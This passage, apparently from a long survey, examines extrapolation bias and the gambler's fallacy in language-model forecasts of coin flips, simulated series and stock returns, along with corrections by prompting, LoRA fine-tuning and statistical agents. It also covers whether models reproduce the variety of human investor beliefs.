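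Tokenization was another possible cause. Some models can write two flips as one token, such as "HT", and Llama 3.1 did this in about a quarter of its steps. When Van Koevering and Kleinberg blocked these tokens, the alternation rate rose only from 0.624 to 0.640, and they concluded that combined tokens are not the cause. The test is weaker than it looks, because with the prompt used in this test, the model wrote no combined tokens even when it was allowed to.

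Finally, they examined the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the next flip from the activations at each layer. It did about as well at the first layer as at the last, so they concluded that information about the next flip is present from the start.

The probe may have succeeded by learning only that the model tends to switch, which the sequences already show. The first layer's activations contain the flip the model has just processed, so if the model usually switches, the opposite of that flip is a good guess. Llama 3.1 switches about 65 percent of the time when it puts spaces between flips, and the probe on its first layer was right 63 percent of the time.

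Van Koevering and Kleinberg also applied the model's output step to the activations at earlier layers, to see what the model would have written if it had stopped there. These early answers were close to chance or worse for most of the network, but their accuracy reached 66 to 89 percent in the last quarter of the layers. The model therefore seems to settle on its next flip late in the calculation. This helps locate the bias within the network, but it doesn't show which stage of training introduced it.

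### Could experience justify the error?

Many everyday series, such as prices, populations and temperatures, stay close to their recent values most of the time, so a sensible forecaster might expect a new series to do the same. Some overextrapolation would then be reasonable when the series turns out to be noise.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose experience gives the forecaster a prior for ρ with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3. After 40 values of pure noise, the estimate of ρ from the data is near 0, with a standard error of about 1/√40 = 0.16. A Bayesian weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The prior has a precision of about 11 and the data have a precision of 40, so the forecaster's best estimate is:

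0.7 × 11 / (11 + 40) = 0.15

People in Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment had a perceived persistence of 0.45 at ρ = 0, three times as high. A much more confident prior could produce that figure but would then fail at other values of ρ. The table compares people with two Bayesian forecasters whose priors both have a mean of 0.7, using the standard approximation √((1 − ρ²)/40) for the standard error.

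| True ρ | Prior with standard deviation 0.3 | Prior with standard deviation 0.12 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

The confident forecaster's estimates of persistence match people's at ρ = 0 but are well below them at 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.8 the forecaster underestimates persistence, while people still overestimate it. A prior centred on a random walk comes closer, but if its estimates match people's at ρ = 0, they are still lower than people's from 0.2 upward. Participants had also seen nearly 80 values by the end of the experiment, which should have weakened the influence of any prior.

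Experience doesn't explain the models' errors any better. At ρ = 0, forecasts from someone with the weaker prior would have a standard deviation of about 5, even allowing for uncertainty about the average of the series, but Qwen3-32B's had a standard deviation of 18.9.

A prior matters more with only 12 monthly returns, as in Chen and colleagues' simulated markets. But a Bayesian with the weaker prior would still estimate a persistence of about −0.7 when the true value was −0.9, and about 0.9 when it was 0.9. GPT-4o gave the latest month almost the same weight in both cases. Experience with actual stock returns would also suggest a prior close to zero, because those returns hardly persist.

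### Expecting reversals from a fair coin

Dorst makes a similar argument, based on experience, about the gambler's fallacy. His forecaster starts by treating three kinds of process as equally likely. A steady process behaves like a fair coin. In a sticky process, a streak becomes more likely to continue as it grows, with a chance of 58 percent after one outcome, 66 percent after two and 90 percent after five. In a switchy process, a streak becomes less likely to continue as it grows, with chances of 42, 34 and 10 percent at the same points.

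The forecaster then watches a fair coin. A sticky process would produce many long streaks, so she soon has evidence against it when few appear. A switchy process produces mostly short streaks, and after a short streak the probabilities it implies stay close to 50 percent, so it is harder to tell from a fair coin. On average, she therefore rules out stickiness sooner, and while she is still unsure she leans toward expecting a reversal.

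With a perfect memory the effect is tiny. After 150 flips the forecaster is about 95 percent sure that the process is steady, and she gives a streak of three a 49 percent chance of continuing. Dorst gets a larger effect by limiting the forecaster's memory. If she has seen 1,000 flips but remembers only how many heads came up in each block of 50, she puts the chance of continuation at 47.2 percent after a streak of two and 45.8 percent after a streak of three. With only seven larger blocks, the chance is 44.5 percent after a streak of three but rises to 57.1 percent after a streak of eight, because a long streak is evidence that the process is sticky. Dorst cites several experiments in which people also expect short streaks to end and long ones to continue.

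Rabin assumes that people picture a process in which an outcome becomes less likely after it occurs, but does not explain why they don't picture one in which it becomes more likely. Dorst's account improves on Rabin's urn in this respect by deriving the preference from the evidence.

Dorst's result depends on how he defines the processes, though. If the chance of a switch depended only on the last flip, and was 60 percent for a switchy process and 40 percent for a sticky one, the two would be exact mirror images. Flips of a fair coin would then count equally against both, and the forecaster would on average expect neither a reversal nor a continuation. Dorst reports that his result holds under several other definitions, including one that resembles drawing cards from a deck, but the asymmetry still needs a process in which longer streaks have more effect on the next flip.

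A more serious objection is that the forecaster's probabilities look biased only because Dorst always shows her a steady process. If the three kinds of process were equally common, as she assumes at the start, her probabilities would be correct on average. The argument therefore shows that someone who doesn't know the process can reasonably expect a reversal, which is weaker than showing that expecting one is reasonable with a fair coin.

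Dorst replies that few people can be certain that coin flips are independent, since a tossed coin lands on the side that started face up about 51 percent of the time. But an effect of one percentage point, whose direction depends on how the person picks up the coin between tosses, hardly justifies giving stickiness and switchiness a third of the probability each. Rao and Hastie's participants also expected reversals from a bingo cage, although they knew that each ball was put back after it was drawn. Dorst answers that people in such cases may know that the outcomes are independent but fail to use that knowledge when they forecast. This is close to what most psychologists mean by the gambler's fallacy.

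Dorst's theory is about people, but it could in principle apply to a model that was unsure about a coin. GPT-3.5's predictions after runs of heads had the shape the theory predicts. The effect of format on the Llama models is harder to explain this way, because a forecaster's doubts about a coin should not depend on the spaces between the letters.

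## Correcting the bias with prompts, fine-tuning and statistical tools

Researchers can try to correct a bias without knowing where it came from. They can reword the prompt, train the model further on better forecasts, or have the model run a statistical analysis instead of forecasting directly.

### Rewording the prompt

Chen and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt they used to have GPT-4o forecast the S&P 500 from its last 12 monthly returns. Three changes each added one instruction: to think step by step, to consider an appropriate model, or to avoid human biases. For the fourth, they had GPT-4o reflect on Greenwood and Shleifer's study of investor surveys and write a new prompt based on it. The new prompt included a statement that investors tend to expect recent returns to continue and that these expectations predict actual returns badly, followed by an instruction to consider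 whether the recent pattern was likely to reverse or persist.

In the table, a weight of 9.2 means that a return one percentage point higher raised GPT-4o's score by 0.092 on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Change to the prompt | Weight on the latest month | Sum of the weights on all 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 40.2 |
| Think step by step | 9.1 | 37.2 |
| Consider an appropriate model | 7.6 | 37.6 |
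| Avoid human biases | 9.7 | 32.7 |
| Reflect on Greenwood and Shleifer | 6.2 | 30.7 |

The best prompt cut the weight GPT-4o put on the latest month's return by about 30 percent. Most of the remaining weight is still overextrapolation, since none of the 12 monthly returns had a detectable relation to how the market did over the next six months. The prompt also lowered the weights on older months, so the latest month's share of the total fell only from 23 to 20 percent, and GPT-4o still favoured recent returns.

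This prompt also works only if its author already knows which mistake the model makes. A warning against trends could make forecasts worse for a series with a persistence of 0.9, where following the trend would be nearly right.

Gao and colleagues got similar results from Qwen3-32B. When they defined extrapolation bias in the prompt and told the model to avoid it, the weight on a stock's latest monthly return fell from 0.394 to 0.234. When they told the model it was a sophisticated rational investor, the weight rose to 0.430. Even after the warning, stocks with higher forecasts later did slightly worse than others. The warning apparently made the forecasts less extreme but did little to change which stocks the model preferred.

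Gao and colleagues also tried the warning on simulated series. The overreaction coefficient b moved from −0.260 to −0.150 at ρ = 1 but only from −0.456 to −0.438 at ρ = 0, where the series is pure noise. Because b can stay the same or even become more negative there when forecasts improve, the small change doesn't prove that the warning failed.

Bini and colleagues asked their twelve models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, a theory in which people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and by 3.3 points on questions about beliefs. The gain on beliefs is small enough to be chance. The theory takes probabilities as given, so there was little reason to expect it to improve beliefs. Bini and colleagues did not try this prompt in their chart experiment,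 so its effect on forecasts of number series is unknown.

Longer instructions did no better. On three questions about risky choices, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which did not help. They also tried summarizing the errors that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people and told the model to avoid them. Rational answers were then 29 points less common than with the role alone, which Bini and colleagues suspect was due to information overload. GPT-4o's summary of Greenwood and Shleifer may have worked better because it ended with a specific question about the data, whereas the Kahneman and Tversky summary listed five effects and left the model to work out what to do about them.

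GPT-4o shows the bias even though it can describe it. When Chen and colleagues asked which biases investors show when they use past returns, it named and defined extrapolation and recency bias. It could also summarise the evidence that stock returns tend to reverse in the short run. Similar prompts did little to correct its other errors. Its forecasts for individual stocks remained 0.56 to 0.87 points a month above the historical average, compared with 0.61 without correction, and its 80 percent ranges still contained only 70 to 72 percent of actual returns. Asking for the probability of each range of returns, which makes people less optimistic, did not help GPT-4o.

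### Telling the model what its answer is for

A user might also explain what a forecast is for, hoping that the model will take more care. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, found that this can itself create a bias. They gave GPT-4o-mini transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss results with analysts, and had it score each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. In one version they added a sentence saying that the score would help predict the company's stock return for a given month. They then compared the returns of the highest-scoring fifth of companies with those of the lowest-scoring fifth.

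Up to the model's knowledge cutoff in October 2023, the top fifth beat the bottom fifth by 1.55 percentage points a month with the extra sentence and by 1.07 without it. After the cutoff, the gaps were 2.27 with it and 2.24 without it. More careful analysis of the transcripts should have helped in both periods, so Cao and colleagues conclude that the sentence led the model to draw on patterns from its training data that were related to later returns. The later period covers only about 15 months, so the comparison is rough, but a regression that controls for each company's market risk, size and valuation gives the same result.

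When researchers test a corrective prompt on old data, a prompt that mentions the goal could seem to improve the forecasts when it has only made the model rely more on its memory. These tests therefore need the same safeguards against lookahead bias as forecasts do.

### Low-rank adaptation

Gao and colleagues attribute the bias to the model's parameters, so they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B. Retraining all 32 billion parameters would be expensive and could damage the model's other abilities, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

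Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers, x. A layer transforms it by multiplying it by a large table of parameters, the weight matrix W. LoRA adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A:

output = Wx + BAx

Suppose W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million parameters. With a rank of 16, A has 16 rows and 5,000 columns, and B has 5,000 rows and 16 columns. Together they have 160,000 parameters, less than 1 percent of the number in W. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves as before. During training, the model answers a prompt, and only A and B are adjusted to bring its answer closer to a target. Gao and colleagues stopped when the forecasts no longer improved on a separate validation set. At the end, BA can be added to W, which leaves a model of the original size. The whole procedure cost a few hundred dollars.

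For the simulated series, the target was the conditional expectation, the best forecast for someone who knows ρ. The prompt did not include ρ, so the model had to learn to estimate persistence from the 40 values it received. The training set had about 30,000 examples, from 128 series at each of the six levels of ρ.

After this training, b was between −0.073 and −0.003 (−0.027 at ρ = 1) and could not be distinguished from zero at any level of ρ. Because b is an unreliable measure, as a check the table compares the standard deviation of the trained model's forecasts with that of the best forecasts.

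| True ρ | Best, one step ahead | Trained model, one step ahead | Best, two steps ahead | Trained model, two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 12.1 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 0.8 | 11.8 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 14.8 | 9.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 25.9 | 21.3 | 26.5 |

Training greatly improved the one-step forecasts, which had a standard deviation of 18.9 at ρ = 0 beforehand. The two-step forecasts were much worse. For pure noise they should always be 0, but they averaged 6 and varied widely.

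These poor two-step forecasts help explain why b looks so good at ρ = 0. If they are unrelated to the later one-step forecasts, b is minus the variance of the one-step forecasts divided by the sum of the one-step and two-step variances, which is −16/(16 + 146), or about −0.10. With the same one-step forecasts and perfect two-step forecasts, b would have been −1. The near-zero b at higher persistence is better evidence, because forecasts with the right spread but no relation to the series would have produced a clearly negative b.

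The test series were new, but they had the same six levels of persistence, the same average and the same shock size as the training series. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the correction would carry over to a series that varies around 100, or to one with an upward trend.

### A corrected bias or a new belief?

For stocks, Gao and colleagues used the next month's actual return as the target, because the best forecast is unknown. They trained the model on returns from 2001 to 2011, used 2012 to 2015 for validation and tested it on 2016 to 2024. The model's weight on the latest month's return fell from 0.394 to −0.120, so a 10-point gain in that month now lowered its forecast by 1.2 points.

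The trained model expected a reversal about two and a half times as strong as the actual one, which was about 0.5 points and barely distinguishable from zero. After training, when one stock's forecast was a point higher than another's, its return was 0.14 points higher on average, whereas before training it had been lower. With ideal forecasts the difference in returns would be a full point, so the differences between the model's forecasts were about seven times too large.

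Training also made the forecasts too high. The average forecast rose from 1.1 percent a month, which matched the average return, to 2.9 percent, or 41 percent a year. One possible reason is that a language model learns which answers are likely, not what their average is. The two are nearly the same when the model is trained on calculated best forecasts, but actual returns are so scattered that the most likely string of digits can be far from their average.

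The trained model seems to have learned a new assumption, that returns reverse, although Gao and colleagues describe the result as a corrected bias. The new assumption is better founded than the old one, because researchers have documented short-term reversals in stock returns since at least 1990. But if recent winners began to keep winning, the model would make the opposite mistake and predict reversals that don't happen.

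Training on simulated series is different because the correct answer depended on the persistence, so no single rule would have worked. A researcher could check what the stock-trained model learned by giving it simulated returns with a persistence of 0.6. If it still forecast reversals, it would have learned a fixed rule about returns rather than how to judge them. Gao and colleagues tested each trained version only on the kind of data it was trained on.

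### Agents that run the statistics

An ordinary regression can also estimate how returns depend on past returns, and anyone can inspect its weights. On the simulated series it comes close to the best forecasts, although with 40 values it underestimates ρ by about (1 + 3ρ)/40 on average. If ρ is 0.8, the average estimate is about 0.715, so after a value of 20 the regression would forecast 14.3. The best forecast is 16, and people would forecast 18.2. But the regression's bias is known and shrinks as data accumulate.

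With real returns, the harder problem is deciding whether there is any pattern to estimate. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) tests how well agents make this decision in a simulation where they build their own forecasting models. The agents were based on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and Qwen3-32B. Each received 700 months of returns and eight series that might predict them, and had to say whether its model would beat the historical average over the next 360 months.

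In 110 of the samples, nothing predicted the returns, yet the agents expected to beat the average in 16 percent (Sol), 34 percent (Opus), 35 percent (Qwen) and 44 percent (Terra) of them. A standard regression test that corrects for the number of predictors tried gave a false positive in 8 percent.

The correction matters because a search through many candidates usually turns up something. In 80 of the samples without a pattern, Liu ran an ordinary test at the 5 percent level on the best-looking candidate, which passed in 41. An agent that trusted the best result would therefore have been wrong about half the time. The agents were more careful than that, but not careful enough. The standard test corrects for the search by requiring the strongest result among nine possible predictors (the eight series and the average return over the past year) to pass a threshold nine times stricter than usual.

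Liu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agents to expect success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5 percent level, accounting for everything they had tried. The table shows how often they expected success with and without this rule. Liu reran Sol and Terra for the comparison, so their figures without the rule differ slightly from the earlier ones.

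| Agent | No pattern, without the rule | No pattern, with the rule | Real predictor, without the rule | Real predictor, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The real predictor explained 1 percent of the variation in returns, and the standard test found it in 56 percent of samples. The rule nearly eliminated false discoveries, but Sol and Terra then missed most of the real ones. Even a standard test with a false-positive rate of only 1 percent would have found the predictor in about 25 percent of samples.

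Without the rule, Opus and Terra found the real predictor more often than the standard test did, but mainly because they accepted weaker evidence. When Liu loosened the standard test until it made as many false discoveries as each agent, none of the three commercial agents clearly outperformed it, and Qwen did much worse.

The agents' conclusions also depended on what they read about earlier research. In another set of samples, some with a real predictor and some without, Liu told them either that prior research pointed to a genuine signal or that timing the market was very unlikely to work. Opus expected success in 61 percent of samples after the optimistic sentence and 32 percent after the sceptical one, while Terra expected it in 87 and 34 percent. A careful analyst would give prior research some weight, but these sentences cited no evidence.

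The agents were overconfident too. When the three commercial agents predicted that their models would beat the historical average, they gave this a probability of 59 to 69 percent on average, but the models did so in only 35 to 48 percent of these cases.

Liu suggests letting an agent search for a forecasting model, then judging the result with a fixed test on data the agent has never had access to. In a trial of this approach, the test made false discoveries in at most 5 percent of samples without a pattern, but it found only 25 to 28 percent of the real predictors. The trial withheld 360 months of data, or 30 years of returns. With real returns, those years would also have to be missing from the language model's training data, and Opus could recall some historical returns without tools.

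## Whether models reproduce the mix of trend followers and contrarians

Fine-tuning on past returns switched Qwen3-32B from expecting winning stocks to keep winning to expecting them to fall back. Each version applied one rule to every stock. That suits a forecaster, but a model standing in for a population needs to reproduce both the people who expect a rise to continue and those who expect it to reverse. On average, the investors in Greenwood and Shleifer's surveys became more optimistic after good years, but some may not have.

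### How many people expect trends to continue

Economists can sort people into belief types by asking them for stock market forecasts more than once and checking how the forecasts respond to recent returns. *Subjective stock market expectations* (Winter, 2019) summarises three types that Dominitz and Manski defined in 2011. Persistence types expect recent market movements to continue, mean-reversion types expect them to reverse, and random-walk types think returns are independent over time and forecast from the historical record. Dominitz and Manski had only two observations of each person, so one careless answer could put someone in the wrong group.

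*Heterogeneity in households' stock market beliefs* (von Gaudecker and Wogrolly, 2020) uses data on 3,030 Americans, with an average of 26 observations each, collected between 2008 and 2016. Respondents gave the chance that shares in large companies would be worth more in a year, and the chances of a gain or a loss of more than 20 percent. Von Gaudecker and Wogrolly converted these answers into expected returns. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort respondents into five groups by how optimistic they were, how much their answers varied, and how their answers moved with recent returns and the tone of television news about the economy.

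| Group | Share of people | Average expected return over a year | Reaction to a good month for shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimists | 25% | −5.6% | None |
| Mean reverters | 19% | 0.3% | Less optimistic |
| Extrapolators | 17% | 0.8% | More optimistic |
| "Ignorants" | 13% | 2.8% | Almost none |
| Sophisticates | 26% | 4.7% | Slightly more optimistic |

The "ignorants" often answered 50 percent and, when asked, said this meant they were unsure. The sophisticates knew the most about the stock market, and their forecasts came closest to its historical return of 7.3 percent.

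Extrapolators and mean reverters are about equally common, so their reactions largely cancel out in the average. When the Dow Jones index's return over the past month was 4.3 percentage points higher, the average forecast was only 0.13 points higher. A model that reproduced this average would hardly react to the market and would resemble neither group.

The shares are approximate. When von Gaudecker and Wogrolly tested how well the groups fitted individuals, the assigned group was the only plausible one for 35 percent of people and was not plausible for about 40 percent. The poor fit is partly because the test measured only how well each group's equation predicted a person's forecasts, while the clustering also used other features. The shares also change over time. Heiss, Hurd and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics and heterogeneity of subjective stock market expectations*, found that the mix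 of types shifted noticeably during the 2008–2009 financial crisis.

Trend followers and contrarians differ in how they trade shares as well as in how they answer surveys. Andersen, Dimmock and colleagues, in *Extrapolators and Contrarians*, measured people's forecasting errors in a laboratory and matched them to records of the same people's share trades. Most participants extrapolated, but a large minority were contrarians. Extrapolators tended to buy shares that had risen, and contrarians bought shares that had fallen.

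### A population in three groups

Suppose the market has just risen, and 40 percent of people expect a further gain of 2 percent, 30 percent expect no change and 30 percent expect a loss of 2 percent. The mean forecast is 0.4 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.2 percent, and the standard deviation is about 1.7 percentage points.

A model that always answers 0.2 matches the mean, although nobody in the population gave that answer. A model that always answers 2 matches the most common belief but leaves out 60 percent of people. The Wasserstein distance measures how far each model is from the population, as the smallest average distance its answers would have to move to match the population's.

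| Model's answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance from the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Always 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.44 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Bell curve around 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.64 |
| 40% say 2, 30% say 0, 30% say −2 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0 |

The best single answer by this measure is 0, the median. Answers drawn from a bell curve around the mean do much better than any single answer, even though a bell curve contains no distinct groups. A drop in distance is therefore weak evidence that a model has reproduced the population's beliefs.

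A model can fail to reproduce the population in three ways:

- **Too little spread.** The answers cluster more tightly than people's do. A model that always answers 0.2 is the extreme case.
- **A missing type.** If 55 percent of a model's answers are 2 and 45 percent are −2, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 2.0, not far from the correct 1.7. But the model never produces anyone who expects no change.
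- **The right spread assigned to the wrong people.** The model gives 2, 0 and −2 in the correct proportions, but the answers don't belong to the people who hold those beliefs. If it hands them out at random, it gives a particular person the right answer with a probability of only 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34.

The third failure shows up only if each simulated person answers more than one question. Suppose the researcher also asks for a forecast after a fall, and people's answers mirror their earlier ones, so that a real extrapolator answers 2 after the rise and −2 after the fall, and a real contrarian does the reverse. If a model draws the two answers independently, only 34 percent of its simulated people will fit one of the three types. The other 66 percent will answer like one type on the first question and like another on the second.

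Describing each person to the model may not do much to reproduce the mix. Von Gaudecker and Wogrolly found that extrapolators and mean reverters are very similar in observable characteristics, so someone's age or education would not indicate which of the two the model should imitate.

### Three ways to measure a model's spread

A researcher can measure the spread of a model's forecasts by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. When the answer is a single token, one run is enough, because the token probabilities show how likely the model is to give each answer. The researcher can also ask the model for the whole distribution, for example how many investors out of 100 would expect a rise.

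These measures can disagree. A model can call a coin fair and still mostly guess tails. Similarly, it could state that 40 percent of investors expect a gain, then forecast a gain in all 100 samples when playing an investor. Its stated distribution describes what it has learned about investors, not how it forecasts in that role.

Token probabilities can mislead when a model reasons before it answers. After arguing that the rise will continue, the model may give "2" a probability of 99 percent. Another run might argue for a reversal and give "−2" the same probability. Neither run's token probabilities would show this disagreement, so finding it requires repeated sampling. Also, if a number spans several tokens and the first is a minus sign, that token's probability covers every negative forecast, large or small.

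### Why answers collapse

Researchers call it mode collapse when a model gives nearly the same answer every time to a question that people would answer in many different ways. This happens partly because every run of a model starts from the same parameters, while each person has a different history. Two runs with the same prompt differ only in which tokens the software samples.

A single set of parameters could still represent many beliefs. In pretraining, a model scores best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If 40 percent of writers in a given situation predict a gain, the ideal model gives that prediction a 40 percent probability. The financial text that models learn from includes both contrarian and trend-following forecasts.

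Post-training tends to reduce this variety. Suppose the raters have the same beliefs as the imaginary population, and each approves only of answers that match their own. A model that always answers 2 wins approval 40 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for a model that answers in the population's proportions, so training that maximises approval favours the single answer. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained version, which slows this loss of variety. West and Potts found the same effect with random numbers, where assistants chose 7 far more consistently than the base models did.

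Raising the temperature only partly reverses the collapse. Suppose post-training leaves "2" with a 98 percent probability, "0" with 2 percent and "−2" with almost none. At a temperature of 2, the first two probabilities become 87.5 and 12.5 percent, but the contrarians are still missing. A high temperature also makes each answer more random without making a simulated person consistent from one question to the next.

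### Forecasters in a laboratory market

The most detailed comparison of individual forecasting rules comes from a laboratory market. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) repeated with language models a 2009 experiment in which groups of six people forecast a price for 50 rounds and earned more for accurate forecasts. The average forecast largely determined the price. In both kinds of market studied, an average forecast of 60 produced a price of 60. An average forecast of 63 produced a price of about 62.9 in markets with positive feedback, which resemble share trading, and about 57.1 in markets with negative feedback, which resemble farming. In farming, producers who expect high prices grow too much, which lowers the price.

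Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues replaced the people with copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, using versions from November 2023. For each human or model forecaster, they estimated this rule:

forecast = α₁ × (last price) + α₂ × (own last forecast) + (1 − α₁ − α₂) × 60 + β × (last price − price before that)

The trend coefficient β is the share of the latest price change that the forecaster expects to happen again. Suppose the price has risen from 60 to 63. Someone with α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0 and β = 0.67 forecasts 63 + 0.67 × 3 ≈ 65. Someone with α₁ = α₂ = 0.5 and the same β, whose last forecast was 61, forecasts 62 + 2 = 64. Both add 2 for the trend, but the first adds it to the latest price and the second adds it to the average of that price and their last forecast.

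People's average β was 0.67 in markets with positive feedback and 0 in markets with negative feedback. The models' β was also clearly positive with positive feedback and near zero with negative feedback. With positive feedback, GPT-4's values were close to people's, and GPT-3.5's were higher.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues let every agent see all past prices but varied how many of its own earlier replies, including the reasoning, it could see. When agents could see only one earlier reply, GPT-4's prices did not settle. The models behaved most like people when they could see three earlier replies and the temperature was 1.

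Even with these settings, the models' rules varied less than people's. In the positive-feedback markets, people formed two clusters. Those in one started from the last price, like the first forecaster in the example, and those in the other adjusted gradually from their earlier forecasts. The models had no separate cluster that started from the last price, even though GPT-4's average β was close to the human average.

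This experiment can't show whether models reproduce contrarian forecasting, because every human participant in the positive-feedback markets followed the trend. Expecting a reversal was a poor strategy there, since higher forecasts pushed the price up. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that the models adapted to the kind of market roughly as people did, but with less variety.

Some of the variety the models showed was noise. In one GPT-3.5 market, a long rise ended when an agent forecast a price 2.5 euros lower than its previous forecast, although it predicted a further rise in its written reasoning. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the high temperature. A researcher who saw only the forecast might have mistaken this agent for a contrarian.

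### Different models as different types

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar market with 15 newer models. Copies of the same model made at least slightly different forecasts, except for copies of Gemini 3 Flash, which always forecast exactly 60, the asset's fundamental value. Despite these small differences, markets made up of a single model ended the same way every time, except those with Qwen3-32B. If copies of one model are too similar, a researcher could use several models.

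The differences between models were much larger. Qwen3-14B extrapolated rises aggressively, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini forecast a price at or very near 60. A group of different models could therefore contain several types of forecaster, but the share of each type would depend on which models the researcher picked, not on how common that type is among people.

A model's type can also change depending on which other models it is grouped with. When Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini 3 Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents, it first forecast 60, then began to follow the trend. GPT-5 Mini made the same switch more gradually and earned less. People switch too. In an earlier experiment, one participant forecast the fundamental value for four rounds before following the trend. How such mixtures affect prices is a separate question, which matters most when many traders rely on similar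 models.

Using several models does not guarantee disagreement either. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) compared ten models with investors on whether companies with good environmental and social records make better investments. All ten models expected the good performers to do well and the poor performers to do badly, while investors' answers varied widely. The models' average scores were +1.19 for good performers and −1.22 for poor ones, compared with +0.36 and −0.67 for traditional investors. None of the ten models represented investors who expect the opposite. The same may be true of trends. In Chen and colleagues' test of the S&P 500, all four models gave positive weight to the latest month, and none behaved like a mean reverter.

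### Asking one model for the mix

Economists often divide traders into fundamentalists, who expect the price to move toward the asset's underlying value, and trend followers. Fundamentalists aren't always contrarians, because when a share is cheap but rising, both groups expect it to rise further. In research on real markets, trend followers become more common before a crash, and fundamentalists usually become more common again after it.

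Gusella and Vicario (2025), in *Generative Agents and Expectations*, tested whether GPT-4o-mini reproduces this pattern. For each month from 1990 to 2020, they gave it the level of the S&P 500, the previous month's level and an estimate of the index's underlying value based on dividends. They asked for the probability that it would choose each strategy and averaged the answers over 50 runs. The weight on the fundamentalist strategy was around 0.7 in the early 1990s and fell in the years before the dot-com crash. Trend following was also prominent before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and the weight moved back toward the fundamentalist strategy afterward. Gusella and Vicario conclude that the model's expectations agree with the earlier research.

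The agreement is in how one average changes over time, so it is weak evidence about the mix of behaviour in a population. An average weight of 0.7 could mean that every run gave 0.7, or that 35 runs gave 1 and 15 gave 0. The model may also have recognised some months, because index levels are widely published. The prompt contained no dates, but two consecutive S&P 500 levels may be enough to identify the late 1990s.

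The artificial data avoid that problem. Gusella and Vicario fixed the current price at 1,333 and varied the underlying value and the previous price across 121 combinations. When the price was below the underlying value, the model strongly favoured the fundamentalist strategy, whether the price was rising or falling. When the price was above the underlying value, trend following became more likely, especially if the price had just fallen. Gusella and Vicario note that this asymmetry has little theoretical support.

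They also asked for the price that each strategy would predict, and the predictions didn't always match the labels. When the price was below its underlying value and falling, the model's "trend follower" forecast a rise, as a contrarian would. The "fundamentalist" expected nearly the whole gap to close in a single period, a gain of about 27 percent when the price was 1,333 and the underlying value was 1,693. The prompt never stated how long a period was, which may explain part of this. But if a period is a month, as in the S&P 500 data, few real investors would expect such a fast correction.

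The prompt supplied the two types, so the model only had to divide its weight between them. A better test of whether it contains a mix of beliefs would be to ask for a forecast without naming any strategy, then sort the individual answers into types, as von Gaudecker and Wogrolly did with people.

### Giving agents a personality

Researchers can also build the differences into the prompts. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) simulated a year of trading in five American stocks with 32 agents. Half started as fundamental traders and half as technical traders, who rely on price and volume patterns. Every ten trading days, each agent reviewed its results and decided whether to switch styles.

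The agents' prompts covered every combination of four traits, from none to all four. Loss aversion should make an agent stick to its style after a bad period, and herding should make it join the majority. Sensitivity to wealth gaps should make it switch when the other style has earned more. Sensitivity to mispricing should move it toward fundamental trading when prices stray from value. Li and colleagues scored each agent on each behaviour and compared the 16 agents with the relevant trait to the 16 without it. The table shows how often an agent with the trait outscored one without it, counting ties as half. A trait with no effect would give about 50 percent.

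| Agents | Loss aversion | Herding | Wealth gaps | Mispricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 55% | 68% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 54% | 59% | 48% |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 55% | 51% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 79% | 68% | 51% | 51% |
| Simple rule-based program | 78% | 81% | 87% | 72% |

Only loss aversion had a clear effect in all four models. Herding was significant at the 5 percent level only in Qwen, and sensitivity to wealth gaps only in GPT-4o-mini. Both results were narrowly significant and could be due to chance, since the three weaker traits involved twelve tests. A conventional program that followed written rules for each trait passed all four tests, so the scores can detect these behaviours.

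The loss-aversion score is less convincing than it appears in the figures. It rises whenever an agent keeps its style after a period worse than the one before, even if both made money, as when gains fall from 5 to 3 percent. The score may therefore reflect a general reluctance to switch. Li and colleagues also compared the agents with theories about traders rather than with records of real people, so the experiment tests whether a model follows its description but not whether the resulting mix is realistic.

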